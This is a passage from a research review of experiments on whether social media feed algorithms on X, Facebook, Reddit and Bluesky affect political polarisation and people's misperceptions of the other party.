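Gauthier and colleagues propose that something like this happened on X. After the experiment, they collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but not significantly more liberal accounts or news organisations. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

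The researchers then checked whether these new follows would affect a feed without the algorithm. The extension recorded each participant's chronological feed even if they were using the algorithmic one. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment, so the algorithm probably caused it. However, only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them would have started on the algorithmic feed.

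This is good evidence that the algorithm changed whom people followed, and that they would have kept following those accounts after it was switched off. It is weaker evidence that the new follows changed their opinions, because people weren't randomly assigned to follow activists. People might have changed their minds after reading posts in the algorithmic feed, then followed accounts they agreed with. Opinions can also persist without reminders from the accounts people follow.

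People who choose the chronological feed may also be unusually easy to influence with an algorithmic one. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. The researchers found that the results held after adjusting for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish to control what one sees. A cleaner test would be to turn the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed, then turn it off again for a random half.

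### Short experiments with YouTube recommendations

The four experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* increased people's exposure to slanted recommendations. In total, 8,883 Americans watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of the experiments, people chose each new video from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the last video in the slanted condition, compared with two in the balanced condition.

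The slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on policy views or affective polarisation. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had first watched a conservative video moved 0.05. Neither shift appeared in the other minimum-wage experiment.

However, the recommendations changed what people watched only slightly. Conservatives shown slanted recommendations chose liberal videos about 12 percentage points less often than conservatives shown balanced ones, a difference of about half a video, since each person made at most four choices. Liberals' choices changed by half as much. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that people don't simply watch whatever a site recommends, but weaker evidence that slanted videos have no effect.

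In the remaining experiment, people could not choose their videos. Some watched a series that became more extreme, while others watched one that stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their views about the minimum wage. But moderates who watched conservative videos ended up with more conservative views than moderates who watched liberal ones, so the survey could detect persuasion. The side the videos took seemed to matter more than whether they became more extreme.

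Sessions in the first three experiments averaged 23 minutes, much longer than in most persuasion studies. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test longer exposure and could have missed a small group of people who are especially easy to radicalise.

### Paying people to leave

If the accounts people follow keep influencing them after the algorithm is off, leaving the platform should have more effect than changing the feed. In the 2020 Meta project, a team led by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The team paid 27 per cent of these users $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 each to stay off for one week.

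Iyer reports that affective polarisation was 0.031 SD lower among people who left Facebook and 0.030 SD lower among those who left Instagram. Neither effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The Facebook estimate was compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of 0.062 SD. People who left Facebook also became worse at recognising real news events, by 0.098 SD, but slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation.

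The average may combine opposite effects in different groups. Strong Democrats who left Facebook became more polarised, while strong Republicans seemed to become less so, although their change was not significant. Strong Democrats may have been seeing something on Facebook that softened their views, but the result could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many groups.

Gauthier and colleagues cite two results to support the idea that leaving a platform has effects that switching off its algorithm does not. In the 2020 study, people who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, although this result did not meet the researchers' own significance threshold. In a 2018 experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for about a month, which reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD.

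The 2018 result is less impressive than it looks, because about half of the effect came from one question in the index. The question asked how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and people who had left Facebook had less chance to see such news. The study also found no significant change in its measures of affective polarisation.

The deactivation studies therefore give only weak support to the explanation based on whom people follow. They also suggest that no change to the ranking would have had much effect in the same six weeks, since leaving the platform removes every post, regardless of author or ranking. But if Facebook shows people some posts that increase hostility and others that reduce it, a ranking that removed only the first kind could have more effect than leaving.

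### Why do the results differ?

The experiments' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on people's politics on either Facebook or X, and no switch, on or off, had a significant effect on affective polarisation. The main difference is that turning X's algorithm on changed people's views about policy and current events.

The length of the studies can't explain why the X experiment found an effect and the three Meta experiments didn't, because the X experiment was shorter. The choice of outcomes explains part of the difference. Meta's researchers mostly asked whether people had become more polarised, and a feed that moved everyone slightly to the right would not change polarisation. People may also change their minds more easily about a new event, such as a criminal investigation, than about a party they have disliked for twenty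 years. But the outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because Gauthier and colleagues asked the same questions of people who turned the algorithm on and people who turned it off, and found no change in the second group.

The best explanation is probably the feed people used at the start. Nearly a quarter of participants on X had been using the chronological feed, so the algorithm could show them accounts they did not know. Participants in the Meta studies were used to ranked feeds, so any lasting effect of those feeds may have occurred before the studies began.

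The platforms also differ in ways that could matter as much. About half of the posts in X users' feeds were political, compared with roughly 7 per cent on Facebook, although the two studies classified posts differently. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, and it also shows many posts by strangers, whom users can then follow. In 2020 Facebook showed people mostly posts from friends, groups and Pages they had already chosen, so it had fewer opportunities to change whom they followed.

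No one has published an experiment that turns Facebook's algorithm on for people who have been using a chronological feed. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the effect on X depended on the direction of the switch or on what X was promoting in the summer of 2023.

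## Does moving hostile posts up or down change feelings towards the other party?

Switching off a ranking algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, including how recent the posts are, who wrote them and how civil they are. Some of these changes might increase hostility towards the other party while others reduce it, leaving no overall effect. In a re-ranking experiment, researchers instead move one kind of post up or down in people's feeds and leave the rest of the ranking mostly as it was.

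### How a re-ranking experiment works

Experiments on real platforms usually need the company's help, which companies rarely give, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Re-ranking avoids this problem because it changes the feed inside the user's own browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain the method to other researchers. It works roughly as follows:

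1. A participant opens a social media site, and the platform sends a batch of posts.
2. A browser extension intercepts the batch before it appears on the screen and sends the text to the researchers' server.
3. A language model scores each post, for example for hostility.
4. The server changes the order, and the browser displays the new feed.
5. Participants answer surveys before and after the experiment, and sometimes in the feed itself.

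The control group's posts are sent and returned the same way, but in their original order. Both groups therefore wait equally long for their feeds, so a slower site can't explain a difference between them.

The extension does not change the feed on a participant's phone. Researchers also cannot access all of the platform's posts, so if they want to promote a post that the platform did not send, they have to find it elsewhere.

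### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used this method on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. They ran the experiment in July and August 2024, when, as Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* recalls, Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump. They looked for posts that expressed any of eight attitudes, which they took from the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues:

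- dislike of the other party's supporters
- willingness to give up democratic principles for the party's benefit
- support for violence against the other side
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have contact with the other party's supporters
- scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view

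An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how posts were classified. A small model first picked out the political posts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the attitudes. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile by this measure, or roughly a tenth of all posts.

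This definition covers more than the most alarming examples. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) mentions posts that call for violence or for jailing the other party's supporters, but the instructions for the last of the eight attitudes also let the model count posts that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance". Such a post had to express three more of the attitudes to qualify, so ordinary argument alone would not have been enough. Still, the experiment tested a broad mixture of partisan content and can't show which kinds affect people.

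The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. They changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts down in one experiment and added them in the other.

The researchers lowered each hostile post by a number of places equal to its position in the feed, multiplied by the number of attitudes it expressed and then by ten. A post in third place with five of the attitudes dropped 150 places. Participants could still reach it by scrolling, but few went that far, and the group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than the control group. In the other experiment, the researchers inserted hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same politics, which raised the number of hostile posts people saw by 23 per cent.

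The table gives the differences from the control groups. All of them are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the out-party, surveyed the day after the experiment (degrees) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the out-party, surveyed in the feed (degrees) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
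| Sadness, surveyed in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Calm and excitement did not change. In the final survey, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported having felt angry or sad while reading social media that week, so the emotional effects were probably brief.

The size of the effect on warmth is uncertain. The day after the experiment, the gain from seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly have been from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But feelings moved in opposite directions in two separate experiments, as the theory predicts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Participants also had little opportunity to give the answers the researchers hoped for, because about three-quarters said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

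Oddly, a 23 per cent increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91 per cent reduction. The inserted posts may have been more powerful. Piccardi and colleagues drew them from the 100 with the highest scores, and most of them probably attacked the out-party, since X had shown them to people with the same politics as the participant. The posts they moved down were a more ordinary selection and would have included attacks on the participant's own side. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effects could differ in size.

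The experiment changed feelings towards the other party, but after correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant effect on the other seven attitudes, including support for partisan violence and for undemocratic practices. They also found no significant effect on how much people used X. Those who saw fewer hostile posts averaged 42.2 minutes a day, compared with 46.8 in the control group, but a study of this size could easily miss a real drop of a few minutes.

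In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests a way to reconcile these results with the null results from the Meta experiments. He thinks changing the political leaning of what people see often does little, but changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. This fits the experiment that moved like-minded sources down on Facebook. It fits less well with the chronological feed experiment, in which the share of uncivil posts on Facebook almost halved without a significant effect on affective polarisation. The amount of politics in the feeds may matter too. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose X feed was at least 5 per cent political, and politics and social issues made up an average of 32 per cent of what participants saw, far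 more than on Facebook.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

A one-week study on one platform can't show whether the effect lasts or whether other changes to a feed would work as well. Stray and colleagues tested five ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose two themselves and three through a competition among researchers. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in the control group, and each ranking had between 1,300 and 1,450 users.

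Several of the rankers use a form of bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts likely to appeal to people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections and context to posts, works on a similar principle. One way to build a bridging-based ranker is to estimate how much each side would value a post and rank it by the lower of the two scores. Suppose Democrats would give one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans would give it 2, while a second post would get 3 from Democrats and 4 from Republicans. Both average 3.5, but the lower scores are 2 and 3, so this method ranks the second post higher.

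The Diverse Approval ranker applied this rule. It replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable, interesting and engaging, with a score of at least 3 for each group. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check these scores against real people's opinions, so if the ranker has no effect, the cause could be inaccurate predictions rather than the rule itself.

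Uprank Bridging looked at how posts and comments were written instead of who would approve of them. Software from Google's Jigsaw unit scored them for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and those with the highest average moved up. A second version, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for hostile language:

score = bridging − ½ × divisiveness − ½ × toxicity

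Here divisiveness covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and portraying people as outsiders, while toxicity covers insults, threats and similar abuse. Suppose a moving personal story that ends by blaming immigrants scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.8 for divisiveness and 0.2 for toxicity, while a polite but dull post scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for both divisiveness and toxicity. Uprank Bridging would put the personal story first, but the second version would put the dull post first, with an overall score of 0.3 against 0.1.

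Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that did not fit people's expectations of the parties, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans. It could also choose posts the user would probably disagree with from sources the user usually agreed with. Its designers hoped to correct exaggerated beliefs about both parties.

Add News filled up to 15 per cent of the feed with posts from 95 reliable news organisations. It gave half the weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and it matched the stories to topics the user already saw.

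### What the rankers changed

The researchers planned in advance to combine all five rankers in their main analysis. The table shows the combined result and the result for each ranker. Asterisks mark differences from the control group that are significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
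|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

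The paper's methods and full tables give the survey outcomes in standard deviations, but a chart caption describes them as running from 0 to 1. The arithmetic supports standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties can run from −100 to 100 degrees, so the main result of 0.027 would mean a change of 5.4 degrees if it were on a 0-to-1 scale. The measured fall was only 1.48 degrees, or about 0.04 SD of the gap.

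The fall in the overall index was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the 1.48-degree fall in the thermometer gap was not. The index fell because people became slightly warmer towards the out-party (0.025 SD) and slightly cooler towards their own (0.028 SD), though neither change was significant alone. About half of the reduction in affective polarisation therefore came from people liking their own party less.

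Comparing the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees from the experiment on X is therefore misleading. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the out-party in that experiment's final survey, so their 2.1 degrees is all greater warmth towards opponents. If the 1.5 degrees divides in the same way as the index, only about 0.7 degrees of it is greater warmth towards opponents.

The estimates for all five rankers pointed towards less polarisation. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, concludes that platforms' usual algorithms tend to polarise people and that most alternatives would be better. That goes too far, because experts had picked these five from many possible rankings for their promise, and three of them had no significant effect alone. Stafford also quotes Jonathan Stray saying that the study was too small to distinguish between the rankers' effects. The study therefore can't show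 that Add News works better than Diverse Approval, or that moving toxic posts down has any benefit beyond that of moving constructive ones up.

The evidence is weaker for Facebook and Reddit than for X. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the rankings changed, the estimated reduction fell to 0.015 SD and was no longer statistically significant. That analysis included far fewer people, so it does not show that the rankers work only on X.

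Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other party's supporters, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve news knowledge. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankers may have improved people's general view of others, but trust was a secondary outcome, and the lack of an effect on empathy counts against a broad change.

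### Did people like the new feeds?

The survey on experiences asked whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Their answers became slightly worse overall, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people did not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed some existing posts. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting and that posts contradicting people's views can be unpleasant.

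Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation but also the largest decline in reported experiences. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the more promising of the two, because it had almost the same estimated effect on polarisation without a significant decline in experiences. A trial on the social network Bluesky also suggests that a feed can be less hostile without being less pleasant. Northwestern University (2026) reports that giving less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly reduced exposure to toxic content, and that people still enjoyed the platform.

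The changes in time spent were small. With all five rankers combined, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that less polarising feeds need not conflict with a company's business interests. Stray says the team does not know why X differed. Stafford suggests that X's usual feed may be so infuriating that people found the new rankings a relief, though he calls this speculation.

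The increase in time spent on X may not apply to all five rankers. The combined figures for time on all three platforms are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, even though the other three rankers had different effects. A simple average of the five estimates for X is only about 0.13 minutes, or 8 seconds, and Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute. The results support the claim that some rankings can reduce hostility without making people use X less, but not the claim that less polarising rankings generally increase its use.

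### Small effects that continue and larger ones that fade

One-off treatments have much larger effects at first. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the effect faded within two weeks. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), Westwood argues that efforts to change individuals can't succeed while politicians and the media gain votes and viewers from outrage.

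Stray and colleagues reply that a ranking is one of the incentives that reward outrage, so changing it avoids this objection. A platform can also keep a new ranking running, whereas few people would repeat a 20-minute exercise every fortnight indefinitely. This is a good argument, but it changes the meaning of "durable", because Holliday and colleagues examined whether effects last after a treatment ends. The re-ranking experiments measured feelings while the new feeds were still running or, in the experiment on X, the day after they ended. Nobody knows how quickly feelings would return to normal if a company restored its old ranking.

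The larger study also ran for six months, but the rankers had less time than that to work before the last survey, which participants answered in January. The two Uprank Bridging rankers had started in early September and the other three in October, though not until 21 October on Facebook. The results therefore show effects after three or four months at most. That is still far longer than most studies of this kind, and long enough for the novelty to wear off.

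A change in what people see can also last because they choose it. Stray and colleagues compare their result with a 2021 experiment by Levy, who asked social media users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics. Affective polarisation fell by 0.03 SD, or 0.96 degrees, close to the effect of the five rankers. Similar results from two different methods make a small real effect more believable. But Piccardi and colleagues note that another field experiment found that exposure to the other side increased polarisation, so the effect probably depends on which opponents people see and what those opponents are saying.

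### Would a small effect matter across a whole platform?

Applying a ranking to millions of users affects more people, but does not by itself increase the effect on each person. The average participant in the larger study rated their own party about 40 degrees above the other, so a fall of 1.5 degrees removes less than 4 per cent of that gap.

The effect may well be larger if a company adopted the ranking. The extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms, while just over half of participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Most of what they saw, including everything on their phones, came through the usual rankings. Their friends' feeds did not change either, and changing everyone's feed might also lead people to share fewer hostile posts.

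These experiments could not capture how politicians, journalists and other people who post for an audience would respond, and that response might matter even more. If insults no longer spread, a party's social media team might write fewer of them, much as the Polish party said it wrote more after Facebook's change in 2018. But teams would also learn to write posts that score well under the new system. A post can calmly accuse opponents of wanting to destroy the country and include a touching personal story, and a model that scores posts for compassion and reasoning might promote it.

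Stray and his co-authors also think the effect could compound over time. Their main estimate combines surveys from the week before the election and from January, so it does not show whether the effect grew between the two.

Other features of the studies could make the effect on the general public smaller. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to find their participants, who had to use a desktop computer and agree to let researchers alter their feeds. Only 3,739 completed the last survey, though people in the control group were about as likely to drop out as the others. About 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned that way, but the effect on polarisation did not differ clearly by party. Piccardi and colleagues paid people to use X every day during an unusually dramatic summer and left out those who saw little politics. Someone who uses Facebook mainly for family photographs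 sees fewer hostile posts, so moving those posts would change their feed less.

If a company only wants to make people slightly less hostile to their opponents, an inexpensive change to its ranking may be worthwhile even if it reduces hostility by only 1.5 degrees. Neither experiment provides evidence that re-ranking helps prevent political violence or protect democratic rules. Participants in both disliked the other party a little less, but their support for violence against it did not change detectably.

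## Do feeds make people misjudge what the other side is like?

The re-ranking experiments mainly measured how warmly people felt towards the opposing party. Researchers know much less about whether feeds also give people false beliefs about that party's supporters, for example about how many are hostile or extreme.

### A feed is a poor sample of a party

People who know few supporters of the other party may assume that the posts they read are typical of that party's supporters. Suppose a platform has 100 Republican users. Three are hostile towards Democrats and each write ten hostile posts a day, while the other 97 each write one ordinary post a day. The hostile users then write 30 of the 127 posts, or 24 per cent. If the ranking shows each hostile post to twice as many people as an ordinary one, hostile posts make up 60 of every 157 posts that people see, or 38 per cent.

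A reader may also misinterpret what she sees. In the last row of the table, we assume she mistakes one in ten ordinary posts for a hostile one.

| Group | Hostile share (%) |
|---|---|
| Republican users | 3 |
| Posts they write | 24 |
| Posts the ranking shows | 38 |
| Posts the reader thinks are hostile | 44 |

If a reader concludes that 44 per cent of Republicans are hostile, she is wrong by 41 points, but researchers can't tell why from her answer. To separate the effects of who posts, what the ranking selects and how readers interpret the posts, they have to survey supporters who never post, compare the ranked feed with another one, and ask people who post what they felt when they wrote.

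On a large platform, 3 per cent of users can be hundreds of thousands of accounts, so each insult the reader sees may come from someone new. She might notice if the same three people wrote them all.

Ranking may add less than the example assumes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that 46 per cent of political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were hostile, compared with 38 per cent in the chronological one. These shares imply that ranking favoured hostile tweets over other political tweets by about 1.4 to 1. At that ratio, hostile posts would fill 30 per cent of the feed in the example, only 6 points more than their share of the posts that users wrote. Over time, however, ranking may also affect who posts, because it gives people who write hostile posts a larger audience.

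### Who writes the posts

A small minority of users writes most of the political content on social media. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2025 preprint by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, describes this pattern as consistent across platforms, periods and cultures.

The people who post most about politics also tend to dislike the other party most. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used data from the American National Election Studies to show that people with larger thermometer gaps reported posting about politics more often on both Facebook and Twitter, now X, in 2020 and 2024. The survey did not examine the posts, and someone who dislikes the other party may still write about it politely.

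Posts can give the wrong impression of which party has more users on a platform. In 2024, X's users still leaned slightly Democratic, but when Törnberg weighted them by how often they posted, Republicans had a modest lead. In 2020, Democrats had led by about 45 percentage points on the same weighted measure.

On Reddit, 3.1 per cent of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months, and those accounts wrote a third of all comments, including harmless ones. These figures come from an earlier study cited in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025). On average, these accounts therefore wrote about 16 times as many comments each as other active accounts. Part of that difference comes from the definition, since someone who writes thousands of comments has more chances to write a toxic one.

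### How readers interpret outrage

Readers may also see more anger in a post than its author felt. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter during political controversies in 2020, such as the Senate hearings on Amy Coney Barrett's nomination to the Supreme Court. Software identified political tweets that expressed high or low outrage. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, the researchers asked its author how outraged and happy they had felt while writing it, and 333 authors answered. Democrats and Republicans then read the tweets without names and estimated the authors' feelings on the same seven-point scale.

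The researchers repeated the test with groups of 110, 190 and 350 readers. Each time, readers rated the authors' outrage about 0.6 points higher than the authors themselves had, but did not significantly misjudge their happiness. The more readers used social media to learn about politics, the more they overestimated outrage, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data in these three studies, but the results held after he corrected it.

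The comparison relies on what the people who wrote the posts reported about their own anger. They may have played it down when a university researcher asked, or written more angrily than they felt. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate exaggeration by writers from misreading by readers. Heterodox Academy, an American organisation that promotes diverse viewpoints in universities, suggests that social media may pressure people to take their side's expected position in public while they hold more nuanced views in private. If so, a reader could understand a post correctly and still misjudge what its writer believes.

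Brady and colleagues then tested how people judge a whole network from its posts. They built two artificial feeds from tweets whose authors had reported similar levels of outrage. The first feed used tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated, and the second used tweets they had judged more accurately. Among 600 participants, those who saw the first feed rated the network's outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those who saw the second. Earlier readers had rated the first feed's tweets only 5.3 on average when judging them one at a time, so people seem to give extra weight to the angriest posts.

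In another experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the first feed thought its members would rate their own party 59 degrees above the other. Those who saw the second feed expected a gap of only 8 degrees. This is strong evidence that people judge how a network's members feel about the parties by how angry their posts sound. But it does not show which group was mistaken, because nobody asked the people who wrote the posts to rate the parties. The higher estimate is close to the 56-degree gap that the national survey found among partisans in 2020.

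### Mistaking many posts for many people

People greatly overestimate how many users write harmful posts. Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies and told them how earlier researchers had identified toxic comments on Reddit. On average, participants thought about 41 per cent of active accounts had posted a toxic comment, but the true figure was 3.1 per cent. In the first study, they also estimated that 47 per cent of Facebook users had shared false news, but the measured figure was 8.5 per cent.

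The size of the error on Reddit depends heavily on the definition of toxicity. The researchers used Google software that estimates what share of people would consider a comment severely toxic. They counted a comment as severely toxic if that estimate was at least 90 per cent, then checked how the result changed with lower thresholds.

| Threshold (% of people) | Accounts with at least one toxic comment (%) | Average overestimate (points) |
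|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.1 | 38.4 |
| 80 | 13.9 | 27.6 |
| 70 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| 60 | 29.4 | 12.1 |
| 50 | 33.1 | 8.4 |

Someone with the loosest definition in mind would therefore have been nearly right. But participants in the second study were good at picking out which of 20 comments met the strict definition, and they still thought 45 per cent of accounts had posted such comments.

In the first study, participants were much more accurate about how much the toxic accounts wrote, estimating 38 per cent of all content when the true figure was 33 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that people may see roughly the amount of toxic content they expect but attribute it to far too many users. This fits the sampling explanation, but a simpler one is that participants assumed all accounts write about the same amount. Someone who wrongly believed that 38 per cent of accounts were toxic would then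 give the same figure for content.

People who spent more time on Reddit, or on social media in general, were no more or less accurate. If feeds caused the errors, heavier users would probably have made larger ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that news coverage of bad behaviour online may contribute, and such coverage could mislead even people who rarely open a feed. People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups of any kind, as they did when estimating what share of Republicans are rich and what share of Democrats are gay.

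In the third study, participants who learned the true figures felt better and saw less moral decline in the country than a control group. They were not less cynical about other people or more trusting of them. The survey questions were about users in general, so the results do not show whether Democrats overestimate the number of toxic Republicans more than the number of toxic Democrats.

### Do social media users have wider perception gaps?

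Surveys specifically about the other party do show a link between misperception and social media. *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) reports that Americans who post about politics on social media misjudged the other party's views by an average of 29 points, compared with 18 for those who do not. Only 26 per cent said they shared political posts, so the people who describe the other party online tend to be a minority who misjudge it more than others do.

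Posting about politics may not have caused the wider gap. People who already think their opponents are extreme may be keener to post, and people who follow politics closely may both post more and see their opponents as more extreme. More in Common, the organisation behind these surveys, found a similar pattern for news. *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* reports that Americans who follow the news "most of the time" are nearly three times as likely to have distorted perceptions as those who follow it less often. Readers of partisan outlets also tend to have wider gaps. More in Common says that cause and effect are hard to establish.

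Following the same people over time gives better evidence, because researchers can compare each person with themselves. For *Social media’s contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections*, Garrett (2019) surveyed Americans three times during each of the 2012 and 2016 campaigns. Social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans, but had no effect on beliefs about his Republican opponent. In 2016 it had no overall effect on false beliefs about campaign issues. *News Use, Political Knowledge* (2026), which covers 18 Western countries, found that people who got news from social media typically had more political misperceptions. Neither study measured beliefs about what the other party's supporters are like.

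### Other reasons people misjudge the other party

The election surveys that Bordalo and colleagues analysed show that Americans were exaggerating the parties' differences as far back as the 1980s, before social media feeds existed. Feeds therefore did not create these perception gaps, though they may have widened them or kept them from closing.

News organisations could produce the same sampling error as a feed if they interview a party's angriest supporters for a better story. Even a centrist outlet might make the parties seem further apart by constantly reporting on polarisation. In *Effects of Over-Time Exposure to Partisan Media and Coverage of Polarization*, Heseltine, von Hohenberg and colleagues (2025) distinguish this effect from that of partisan news, and consider news exposure a key reason people see their society as sharply divided.

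Politicians can also lead people to misjudge ordinary voters. Someone who hears mostly from a party's leaders may assume that its voters are just as extreme. The news outlet Newsy (2020) reported that right-wing leaders frequently misrepresent the other side, but its report is weak evidence of how often politicians do this or how much it changes people's beliefs.

In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. They also dispute that most people see a lot of false or otherwise problematic content, and that algorithms are largely responsible for such exposure. Their review is a good reason to doubt that feeds explain most misperceptions, but feeds could still contribute to a smaller extent.

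### Experiments that change the feed

There is far less causal evidence on whether feed ranking makes people misjudge the other party than on whether it changes how warmly they feel towards it. Researchers have changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people and asked how they felt about the parties. But no published experiment seems to have changed the ranking on a real platform and then compared users' estimates of the other party's views or make-up with what its members reported.

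Experiments with selected or simulated posts show that what people read can affect how divided politics seems. *#PolarizedFeeds* (Banks, Calvo and colleagues, 2020) reports three survey experiments in which people who saw negative tweets perceived a greater ideological distance between the presidential candidates and between their parties. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025), participants joined a simulated network of AI-generated users. More polarised discussions made participants see the debate more as one group against another, but did not significantly change their opinions.

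The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes a 2026 online experiment in which changing how an algorithm selected content affected how accurate and polarised participants' beliefs were. This makes it more plausible that feeds affect perception gaps, but to establish that, a study would have to ask participants about the other party's supporters.

The Bluesky trial is the field experiment that comes closest to answering this question. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, researchers randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a less toxic feed of the researchers' own design. Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. People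 who used the engagement-based feed came to think that their network disliked the other party more, particularly after the election.

This is good evidence that ranking can change beliefs about other users' hostility. But participants judged their own networks, and Bluesky's users lean left. A Democrat whose network is mostly Democrats would be judging how much her own side dislikes Republicans, so her answer would be weak evidence about whether she misjudges Republicans.

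The engagement-based feed also made people less accurate about whether their network considered toxic posts acceptable, but two accounts of the study differ on the direction of the error. According to Northwestern University, users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by the university's business school, reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was. The second version is probably correct, because both accounts describe the result as unexpected, and the researchers had expected toxic feeds to make toxicity seem more acceptable. William Brady, who led the study, suggests that users saw others object to toxic posts and concluded that most of their network disapproved.

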